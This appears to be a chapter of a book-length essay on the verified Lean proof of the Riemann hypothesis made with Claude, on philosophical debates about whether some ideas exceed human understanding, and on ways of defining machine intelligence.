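ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to complex numbers, which have an ordinary real part and a second part that is a multiple of √−1. Each point where the function equals zero adds a ripple to the count of primes up to x. If the zero's real part is b, the ripple grows roughly like xᵇ. The function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which hardly affect the count. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of ½, which would mean that no ripple grows faster than about √x.

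Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". A proof of the hypothesis turns all their conclusions into theorems at once.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the minimum proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. It then ran about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The idea that worked combined several published results in a way nobody had tried, and two mathematicians at the company condensed the argument into a short note for experts. Anthropic didn't expect the technique to lead to a proof of the whole hypothesis.

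### Alpöge and Claude

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who had helped check the August result, announced a full proof on 20 November. According to his timeline, which HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* summarises in Japanese, he began on 6 October with an internal version of Claude. He tried different approaches for weeks, including one that worked directly with the distribution of primes. On 15 November he and Claude combined several of these approaches, and they had the proof a day later.

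Alpöge chose the direction and knew enough number theory to see that an argument from a simpler setting might carry over. Claude then suggested important ways to combine existing methods and did technical work that went beyond his knowledge of some of the fields. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude often "outpaced" him.

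It is hard to say whose limits the result exceeds. Alpöge couldn't have completed the argument alone in six weeks, and Claude's earlier attempt, with encouragement from someone who wasn't a mathematician, had produced only the partial result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, who contrasts Alpöge's expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Nobody has tested whether Claude would have found the proof with a less expert partner.

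The proof uses objects that number theorists know well, such as elliptic curves and theta functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report, one of the proof's central ideas is to build quantities that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. Together, these constraints limit the possible values. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. In the proof, combining the constraints eventually leads to estimates that involve the exponent ½.

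### What Lean checks

Alpöge released 14 compressed archives instead of an ordinary paper. They contain 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in all. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, starting from a few axioms. If the programmer skips a step, the gap appears in the list of assumptions the theorem depends on.

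The kernel can check a proof about prime numbers without any representation of what a prime number is. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel's old-fashioned, completely literal computing with the statistical methods of a language model. Its literalness makes the kernel a good checker of Claude's work, because it would reject the plausible but wrong steps that language models sometimes write.

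A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. If someone redefines the zeta function as a function that is never zero, then "every zero has real part ½" is true because there are no zeros, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. Because of this risk, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in Alpöge's favour. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement.

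| Question | What the communities did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that statement and not an altered one? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
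| Could it be exploiting a bug in Lean? | Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted it |

Only people can answer the first question, since no program can tell what mathematicians meant in 1859. Fortunately, the statement is short. It requires every complex number s for which ζ(s) = 0 to have real part ½, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean has to assign it a value. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument.

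Two of the checking programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect the results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This conclusion doesn't account for the chance of a mistake in the formal statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reduced that chance by using the result to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

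The joint statement certifies only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's release contains five theorems, which also cover the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to count, for example, the primes that end in 7. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on all five theorems. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every file compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the 1.48 million declarations behind them. The generalized result therefore has strong independent support, even without the communities' certification.

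Broader claims have less support. Alpöge expects his method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis too, with more time, but his release doesn't include that proof. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a version for some of the functions that the extended hypothesis covers. Root.cz reports that this code compiles but assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and people still had to confirm that it states them correctly.

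### Twenty-four years of reading

The formal proof is much too long for anyone to read in full. If a mathematician could read and follow each line in ten seconds, the total would be:

17,000,000 lines × 10 seconds = 170,000,000 seconds ≈ 47,200 hours

Reading the Lean proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take a person about 24 years. One of the independent checkers accepted the exported proof in three and a quarter minutes. Ten seconds is a guess, since many lines are bookkeeping that a reader could skip, while others would take an expert an afternoon.

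A different number attracted more attention. In his announcement, Alpöge mentioned an unreadable English version of more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated this as the length of the proof. On 23 November he wrote on X that it was a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he found large numbers very funny and hadn't expected anyone to take this one literally. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still repeated the number as fact in December.

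Landymore (2026), in the Futurism article *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, corrects the figure to 60,000 pages, but that is probably wrong too. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, a more detailed Chinese account of the same post, links the 60,000 pages to a separate piece of Alpöge's work and reports that he called this number a joke as well. The original has no reliable page count, and the only firm measure of its length is the number of lines of Lean.

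### How much of the length was waste?

Alpöge himself described the code as "full of garbage" and correctly thought that most of it was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published two rewrites that prove the same five theorems. One is as compact as they could make it, and the other is longer but easier to read.

| Version | Lines | Reading time at ten seconds a line |
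|---|---|---|
| Original | about 17 million | about 24 working years |
| Readable rewrite | about 300,000 | about 104 working days |
| Compact rewrite | about 76,000 | about 26 working days |

The compact version is less than 0.5% as long as the original. Rubinstein checked it too, and six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. Its estimated reading time is too low, because compressed lines take longer to follow. The readable version is nearly four times as long for that reason. Both versions also rely on Mathlib, so a reader has to know or trust much mathematics that the line count doesn't include.

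Formal proofs are nearly always longer than written ones, because Lean needs steps that a mathematician would leave out as obvious. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by computer scientists, explains a measure of this called the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician, has prepared a 1,155-page account of the Riemann proof, or about 46,000 lines at 40 lines a page. The original Lean code is around 375 times as long as this account, and the readable rewrite is six or seven times as long. So spelling everything out for a computer explains a small part of the original code's length, and most of the rest was waste.

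Nobody knows how short the proof can get. The rewrites show that 76,000 lines are enough, but not that 76,000 are necessary. Likewise, a very long solution found by a program doesn't show that the problem is deep, because the program may have missed a shorter one. For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. But the numbers also form 50 pairs that each add up to 101 (1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on), so a single multiplication, 50 × 101, gives the same answer, 5,050.

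A short proof can still be hard to understand. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres also cites, thought that the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Very few people know all of that, and everyone else would need years of study to recognise the proof's ingredients, however short the code is.

### From code to pages

People began to turn the code into ordinary mathematics almost immediately, with much help from AI. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later, written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide covers only the original zeta function and is openly incomplete. Its main inequality depends on thirteen hypotheses that it states in classical terms but doesn't prove outright, and it still relies on the Lean code for some of its inputs.

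The rh-lean-roadmap project produced a 1,687-page account that, like Naskręcki's, lets a reader trace the argument back to the code. Siniša Slijepčević and his colleagues at the University of Zagreb used their own AI platform to write a complete version with a clearer logical structure. He said in *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, a Croatian news article from srednja.hr, that theirs seemed to be the first written account of the whole proof.

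On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted the shortest version so far, a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb reports that she drew on the original code, Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide, and left out the computational detail to make the main idea clear. An expert can see from the note how the parts fit together, but still needs the longer accounts, or Lean, to be sure that each part is correct.

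No one had fully reviewed the two longest accounts by the beginning of December, and Lean has checked only the code, not the English. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's announcement in September that it had solved a famous question about the flow of fluids. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof didn't correspond to its written one. An account of the Riemann proof could fail in the same way. A model might smoothly explain a step that differs from the one in the code, and a reader who knew that Lean had accepted the theorem might be less inclined to look for the mistake.

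Proofs that people write by themselves are not necessarily easier to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claimed to have proved the generalized hypothesis without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. A computer can check 17 million lines of Lean in minutes, but experts need many months to check 940 pages of ordinary argument.

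### Certain but not understood

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, treats understanding as a matter of degree in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He listed three results that Alpöge and his collaborators had announced that day with heavy use of AI, in order of how far people had "digested" them. The first, about an idealised fluid without friction, came with a proof that people could read. The second, about fluids with friction, used a clear strategy of building an approximate solution by computer and then proving that an exact one lies nearby, but someone still had to write it up properly. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean.

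The certificate settled the question and established every theorem that depended on the hypothesis. But few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis, so the confirmation taught them little, and they still wanted to know why it was true. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao explained that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. A computer can confirm the theorem without anyone learning what the connection is.

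Mathematicians can do less with a proof they don't understand. A mathematician who knows only that a theorem is true can use it as a step in another proof, but she has to know how the proof works to borrow its method or find out whether a weaker assumption would do. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields Medalist, was delighted that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it.

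The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize also depends on people, because its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". The institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

Some people fear a larger loss. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, writing after OpenAI's September announcement, ask in *After Math* (2026) whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many say it has solved chess and Go. Mathematics is only partly comparable to these games. A chess program can win even if nobody understands why its moves work, whereas mathematicians have no opponent to beat and value a proof in large part for what they can do with it afterwards.

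The usual reply is that explanation can come later. Alpöge has said that he intends to understand the argument, teach it and write it up properly. He also thinks the right proof should be simple, and that the many hard steps in this one may mean mathematicians still lack the right definitions. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years. Holtz's six-page note appeared twelve days later. It's too early to tell whether it contains the ideas that experts will end up caring about, but the first attempts to distil the proof have come much sooner than Aaronson expected.

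A proof gets explained only if someone wants to understand it enough to do the work. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, but hundreds of less famous results in OpenAI's October release have to compete for the same readers. If programs keep producing proofs faster than people can digest them, mathematicians will understand the ones they care about most and leave the rest as Lean proofs. Yates suggests that producing new mathematics may no longer be the bottleneck.

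AI can also help with the explaining, as it did in every long account of the Riemann proof. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, had already proposed using AI to deepen human understanding of mathematics rather than replace it. His challenge concerned recent arguments that rule out Siegel zeros, a particular kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. He suggested exploring these arguments through an older, more concrete problem, the search for a "tenth discriminant", which mathematicians had settled decades earlier.

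A readable account doesn't prove that anyone has understood it. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' experiment had to solve positions they hadn't seen before, and the mathematicians who adapted the unit distance proof had to make it work on a new problem. Nobody has reported a comparable test for the Riemann proof. Axiom Math's extension would count as one if a person had worked it out from the main idea, but a program might instead have produced it from the code.

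The Riemann proof shrank by 99.6 per cent in five days, but the longest seven-piece chess endings still have no short explanation.

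## Are there ideas no human brain could grasp?

A grandmaster who can't see the plan behind a 550-move chess win may only need more time and a better memory. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks these are the only limits on human understanding, and that with enough of both, people could understand anything that can be understood. The philosophers Colin McGinn and Jerry Fodor argue instead that the structure of the human mind puts some truths permanently out of reach. Neither side has proved its case. A person can in principle carry out any computation, but could do so without understanding it. But nobody has yet identified a correct explanation that people can't learn for some reason other than its length.

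### One machine that can run every program

In 1936 Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed list of rules. He modelled it on the clerks who then did long calculations by hand. Here is a very simple example, which starts at the right-hand end of a row of binary digits:

| Symbol on the square | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | move one square left |
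| 0 | 1 | stop |
| blank | 1 | stop |

Given 1011, the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, which leaves 1100. In binary, 1011 is eleven and 1100 is twelve, so the machine adds one.

That machine can do only one job. But Turing showed that its rules can be written as symbols on a tape, and that a single machine, called a universal computer, can read any such list of rules and follow it. Agüera y Arcas (2025) notes that people could build one from silicon chips or cogs, or even on a billiard table, and that all universal computers are mathematically equivalent. They differ in speed and in how much memory they have.

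A person with a pencil and enough paper is universal in the same sense. They only have to look at a symbol, find the rule for it, write down the result and move on. A working memory of four items is enough, because everything else is stored on the paper. A person could even run a language model this way, though at ten seconds per arithmetic operation, a model with 100 billion parameters would take them about 63,000 years to produce the first token.

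### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch divides the question into hardware and software. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he says the brain is a universal computer, so its hardware limits only its speed and memory, and people can add to both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Naval's *Deutsch Files II*, another conversation with Deutsch, applies this to alien visitors, whose computers could have more speed and memory than ours but couldn't differ in any other important way.

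Deutsch argues that even if some ideas needed a special part of the brain that people don't have, a device could take its place. Any such part could only receive and send electrical and chemical signals, as the rest of the brain does, and a device could compute the same signals. By this reasoning, someone born without the part of the brain needed for love could have a substitute added.

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond people, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. David Deutsch replies in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lack something that no computer could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world can't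 be explained, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Deutsch also guesses that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, as he thinks people are, so its ideas wouldn't differ in kind from theirs.

### Following the rules without understanding them

Someone could apply the three rules in the table without noticing that the rules add one to a number. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese uses a rule book to match the symbols people pass into the room with sensible Chinese replies. Philosophers still argue about whether the man and the book together understand Chinese, but even if they do, the man has not learned what the conversation was about.

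People can also understand something without computing it. Anyone who sees that an odd number is made up of pairs with one left over can tell, without trying any examples, that two odd numbers always add up to an even one. One participant in the online discussion suggests that understanding a result means being able to form opinions about it, fit it into a picture of the world and transform it in appropriate ways. Carrying out a program doesn't require any of these abilities.

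Deutsch treats software separately from hardware. In his view, to understand an alien's idea, a person would have to acquire the alien's way of thinking, not merely trace its steps on paper. But then universal hardware shows very little about what people can learn. Deutsch told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect too, if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. An argument that people can understand everything would therefore also imply that a chimpanzee can understand quantum theory, even though actual chimpanzees can't. Turing's result doesn't settle the question that matters, which is whether ordinary learning can take a person from what they know now to any correct explanation.

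Memory is also a bigger problem than Deutsch allows. Paper lets people store more, but not consider more at once. Suppose an idea made sense only to someone who kept twenty relationships in mind together, and no grouping could reduce the number. A reader with all twenty written down would still take them in a few at a time. Another participant in the discussion argues that, in this way, limits of quantity become limits of quality. Deutsch's remedy would be to enlarge the brain, which might work, but the person with the enlarged brain might be unable to explain the idea to anyone with an ordinary one.

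According to Agüera y Arcas, Deutsch believed that nobody could program truly creative AI without first developing a theory of how general intelligence works. Agüera y Arcas predicted in 2025 that this position would weaken once AI clearly added to human knowledge. AI has since done so in mathematics, which makes Deutsch's position harder to defend. His claim about people could still be right, since it doesn't depend on how anyone builds AI.

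### A mind of the wrong kind

McGinn thinks people can't grasp some explanations because of how the human mind forms concepts. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if that mind's ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of the theory. A theory closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and one closed to a monkey may be open to a person, and he sees no reason why the series should end with people.

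McGinn's example is the question of how a brain produces conscious experience. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and considers how people might discover that property. When they look inward, they find experiences but nothing about how these depend on neurons. When they look at the brain, they find objects and events arranged in space, and he thinks no fact of that kind could make the link between neurons and experience understandable. Scientists do form ideas of things they can't see, but McGinn says they do it by extending what they can see, as when they picture a molecule as a very small object. Extending what they see in the brain would, in his view, never lead them to an explanation of experience. A larger brain wouldn't help if it formed its concepts in the same way.

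This answers Deutsch's charge about the supernatural, because McGinn thinks a different sort of mind might find the explanation ordinary. The tides, likewise, have a cause that no dog will ever learn. Fodor also believed in human limits, but he came close to making Deutsch's complaint when he reviewed McGinn's book for the London Review of Books in 1991. He asked how having no explanation differs from having one that only God can understand, since the only explanations people know anything about are explanations for people.

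The weakest step in McGinn's argument is his account of where concepts come from. He admits that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection, and he uses them to imagine a mind that could solve the problem of consciousness. But people already have mathematics, and if it lets them form concepts that don't resemble anything they can see or feel, he needs a further reason to think it could never help them understand consciousness.

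*The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) defines "epistemic boundedness" as the idea that the mind has built-in limits on the problems people can solve, and therefore on what they can know. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), Fodor thought this had to be true of any finite thinking system, because a system's structure determines which thoughts it can have.

Fodor is right that any system with a fixed structure has limits, but it doesn't follow that some other mind could have an explanation that people couldn't grasp. A universal computer has a fixed structure, which can be very simple. It has limits, since no program can decide in every case whether another program will stop, but with enough memory it can run every program there is.

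### Dennett and the monkey

The philosopher Daniel Dennett found McGinn's conclusion embarrassing. Dennett (1991) agrees in *The Brain and its Boundaries* that some things may always be beyond human understanding, but objects that McGinn decided consciousness was one of them without studying the concepts cognitive scientists were developing. He argues that an unaided brain probably can't grasp long division either, and that people manage it by doing part of the work on paper.

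Dennett also rejects the comparison with monkeys. A monkey can't understand what an electron is, but it can't understand the question either, so it isn't puzzled. People do understand questions about consciousness. Dennett asks McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely could never understand the answer. McGinn had mentioned five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but they hardly understand the question, and some grow up to be physicists who understand the answer.

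Another of Dennett's arguments is less convincing. Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky both said that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, so Dennett asks why these shouldn't include the ones that best explain consciousness. But people can follow the grammar of a sentence without understanding its meaning. "Every finite integral domain is a field" is a short, true English sentence, but most people would need weeks of algebra to understand it.

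Dennett thought that describing the brain at the level of its software would provide what McGinn said was missing. More than thirty years later, researchers still don't agree on an explanation of consciousness. That is weak evidence for McGinn's view, and he called a long record of failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". Mathematicians took over 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, so humans can sometimes solve a problem after centuries of failure.

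### Are people to something as apes are to people?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the gap between humans and other animals to argue that a mind could be better than ours in quality and not only in speed. Other animals lack complex language and have only a limited ability to plan or reason abstractly. Bostrom points out that computing power doesn't explain this gap, because elephants and whales probably have more of it than people do. A lack of teaching doesn't explain it either, since chimpanzees still don't catch up when people train them intensively. Fairly small changes in the design of the brain seem to have given humans abilities that apes lack. A brain changed further, or a mind designed differently from the start, might have abilities that people lack.

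The comparison fails if there was only one barrier of this kind and people have already crossed it. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, each with a rigid range of tasks, while people are more like universal computers. Speeding up an adding machine only makes it add faster, while a universal computer can do a new job with just a new program. Language lets people combine old ideas into new ones without any fixed limit, and writing lets them keep the results, so perhaps no later step could make as much difference.

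Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that human brains had evolved for slow, medium-sized objects and could never understand curved space or quantum theory. They would have been wrong, because people with essentially the same brains now understand both. McGinn had used early humans to make the opposite point. He thought it would obviously be dogmatic to claim that Cro-Magnons, who lived in Europe around that time, could know everything. That claim would have been dogmatic, but later history shows that a mind's present ideas are a poor guide to what it can eventually learn.

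That history is also a biased sample, because any mystery people have solved was one they could solve. If some ideas were beyond every human mind, nobody would have written them down for historians to count. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to think such ideas might exist, because the design of a brain evidently affects what it can grasp. But the single step from apes to people can't show whether there is a further step.

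### Knowing what you can't picture

Boudry and colleagues separate two things that McGinn and Chomsky often run together. People may be unable to form a correct theory of something, or they may have the theory but no intuitive grasp of it. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Each extra dimension doubles the number of corners, so a square has 4, a cube has 8 and a tesseract has 16. Four edges meet at each corner of a tesseract, and each edge joins two corners, so it has

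16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges

This calculation is easy to follow, though one may doubt that even mathematicians can picture the result as they picture a cube.

Quantum mechanics is a harder case. It assigns each way an event can happen a number called an amplitude, whose square gives a probability. (Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but ordinary ones are enough here.) Suppose a particle can reach a certain spot by two routes, with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5. Either route alone would give it a 25 per cent chance of arriving. With both open, the amplitudes add up to zero and it never arrives. This is unlike everyday life, where opening a second road to a town doesn't stop people from getting there.

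Physicists nevertheless develop a feel for such results. Beginners have to trust the calculation, but experts can often tell roughly what the answer should be, or sense when one is wrong. Analogies help, and one can build on another. Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used the solar system to explain the atom. Students now learn Rutherford's model and then learn where it fails. Boudry and colleagues accept that even experts may never have a complete intuitive understanding of quantum theory. They expect people nearing the limits of knowledge to find each step harder than the last, as in a swamp, rather than hit a wall.

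Working in groups extends what people can know, but it is less clear that it extends what anyone can grasp. Probably no physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle found in 2012, but Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community understands it collectively. Collective understanding is enough to build a detector and trust its results, but the group may still miss that an idea from one part of the work would solve a problem in another, because noticing this usually takes somebody who understands both. Similarly, a team could divide up the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof and confirm every one without any member understanding why the whole argument works.

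Boudry and colleagues want anyone who declares a problem unsolvable to show that no possible combination of tools would help, including tools that don't exist yet. Nobody could show that. The demand is fair for McGinn, who claims to know that people will never explain consciousness, but someone who only suspects that there are limits doesn't have to meet it. Deutsch couldn't meet a similar demand, because he can't examine every future explanation to check that people could learn it.

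### Too long for a lifetime

Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need as they grow, offers a more practical way to look at this. Deutsch concedes that people couldn't solve many cases of the travelling salesman problem within the age of the universe. The problem is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. With n cities, the number of possible trips is

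(n − 1)! ÷ 2

where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to n − 1. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10³⁰ trips. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe. The task is possible in principle, and for anyone who wants the answer by checking every trip, that makes no difference.

A better method can remove the need to check every trip individually, as with the 2ⁿ combinations of numbers. Researchers have found the shortest trip through tens of thousands of points, and proved it is the shortest, by ruling out huge numbers of trips at once.

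Some true statements, however, have only long proofs. Any true statement of the form "this program eventually stops" has a proof, because someone can run the program and write down each step. Now suppose a formula could take the length of any such true statement and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then try every proof up to that limit, and the program would stop if and only if the computer found one. This would determine whether each possible program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So no such formula exists, and some of these statements have no proof that isn't enormously longer than the statement itself. Mathematicians can shorten some of these proofs by adopting new axioms, but the same argument then applies to the new system.

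This is about as close as anyone has come to the example Dennett asked for. A person could understand such a question but never get through any proof of the answer, at least not from a given set of axioms. An explanation can be out of reach without being astronomically long. Reading five billion words at eight hours a day would take about 120 years. Deutsch can accept these limits because they are limits of speed and memory, but they still mean that no living person will ever follow the proofs or explanations of some truths from beginning to end.

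### What would count as evidence?

The best evidence for McGinn's side would be a correct explanation that experts repeatedly failed to learn. It would have to be short enough to read in a week or so, because otherwise its length could explain the failure. Someone would also have to confirm it was correct without relying on anybody's understanding of it, for instance by using a proof checker or testing its predictions.

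Failure to grasp an idea doesn't prove that no human brain could, since people fail to learn things for many reasons. Patel told Deutsch that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could in principle, but lacked the right knowledge and culture. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. That may be true, but if every failure can be put down to motivation or background, no failure can count as evidence against his view. A fair test would need experts with the right training who badly wanted to succeed, several different teachers, and years of trying.

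It would also have to distinguish a limit on how much the brain can handle from a limit on the kinds of ideas it can grasp. Researchers could give some of the experts more time, better notation and software to track the details. If this help let them apply the explanation to new problems, the result would fit Deutsch's account well. If it made no difference, while an AI system with no more notes or time than the experts could solve the problems, McGinn's account would look much stronger. A theory that people understood and that correctly predicted which brain states go with which experiences would be strong evidence that McGinn was wrong about consciousness.

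The closest anyone has come to testing whether some ideas are beyond the human brain is an experiment in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero. The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could also learn. Some of those they discarded were probably just noise in AlphaZero's numbers, but any idea too strange for people would most likely have been among them. Nobody has yet tried to teach the discarded concepts to a grandmaster.

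## How should intelligence be defined for machines?

Researchers disagree on how to define intelligence, and their choice of definition largely determines whether a program that exceeds human limits counts as intelligent. Some definitions use the human mind as the standard. Others are meant to apply to anything that pursues a goal, such as a person, an octopus or software.

Four programs show how much definitions of intelligence differ. A pocket calculator does arithmetic, a seven-piece tablebase plays chess endings perfectly, AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go, and an internal version of Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. Each does something that no unaided person can do, but hardly anyone would call the calculator intelligent, so a useful definition has to specify what it lacks.

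### Passing for a person

In 1950 Turing proposed an imitation game, now called the Turing test, instead of a definition of intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. If judges can't reliably tell them apart, the machine passes.

In Turing's test, being better than people counts against a machine. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds comes the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected a machine to make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. Too much knowledge can also raise suspicion. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a contest in which a person failed because a judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare.

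The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle objected that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. Block imagined a machine that only looks up its replies in a gigantic table. Nobody could build such a table for conversation, but chess programs use real ones, called tablebases, for endgames. A program with a tablebase can play these endgames perfectly without calculating during the game.

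The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed testing machines on text compression instead of conversation. The better a program predicts text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, so the test gives a score rather than just a pass or fail. In 2007, according to Legg and Hutter, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people managed about 1. GPT-3 was already better than people at guessing the next token, but few would say it was more intelligent.

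Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 clearly passed the Turing test in 2025, and that this barely made the news. The article also describes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people dismiss an ability as mechanical as soon as a machine has it. Wounded pride may be part of the reason they do this. But people also had a good reason to change the test after chess computers beat the champion, because they had wrongly assumed that anything able to play chess that well would be able to think about other things too.

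### Ten parts of a human mind

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. OpenAI's charter defines it by work instead, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The definition matters legally because, under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's special rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and a panel of experts verified the declaration.

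Dan Hendrycks and colleagues offered a more detailed definition that year in *A Definition of AGI*, which requires an AI system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored systems on ten equally weighted broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and speed, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Storing new long-term memories was a particular weakness.

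Mathematics counts for at most 10 per cent of the score, and a program earns all of it by reaching the level of an educated adult, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing. This limit is reasonable for testing whether a machine could do everything a person does, but it means the score doesn't measure how far a machine has gone beyond people.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, think earlier attempts covered too little of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Their Google DeepMind framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

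They propose to test each of the ten faculties with several private tasks, and to give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile gives the share of those people that the system outperforms at each faculty. In their view, a system that does worse than the median person at even one of the ten has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks that most people can do.

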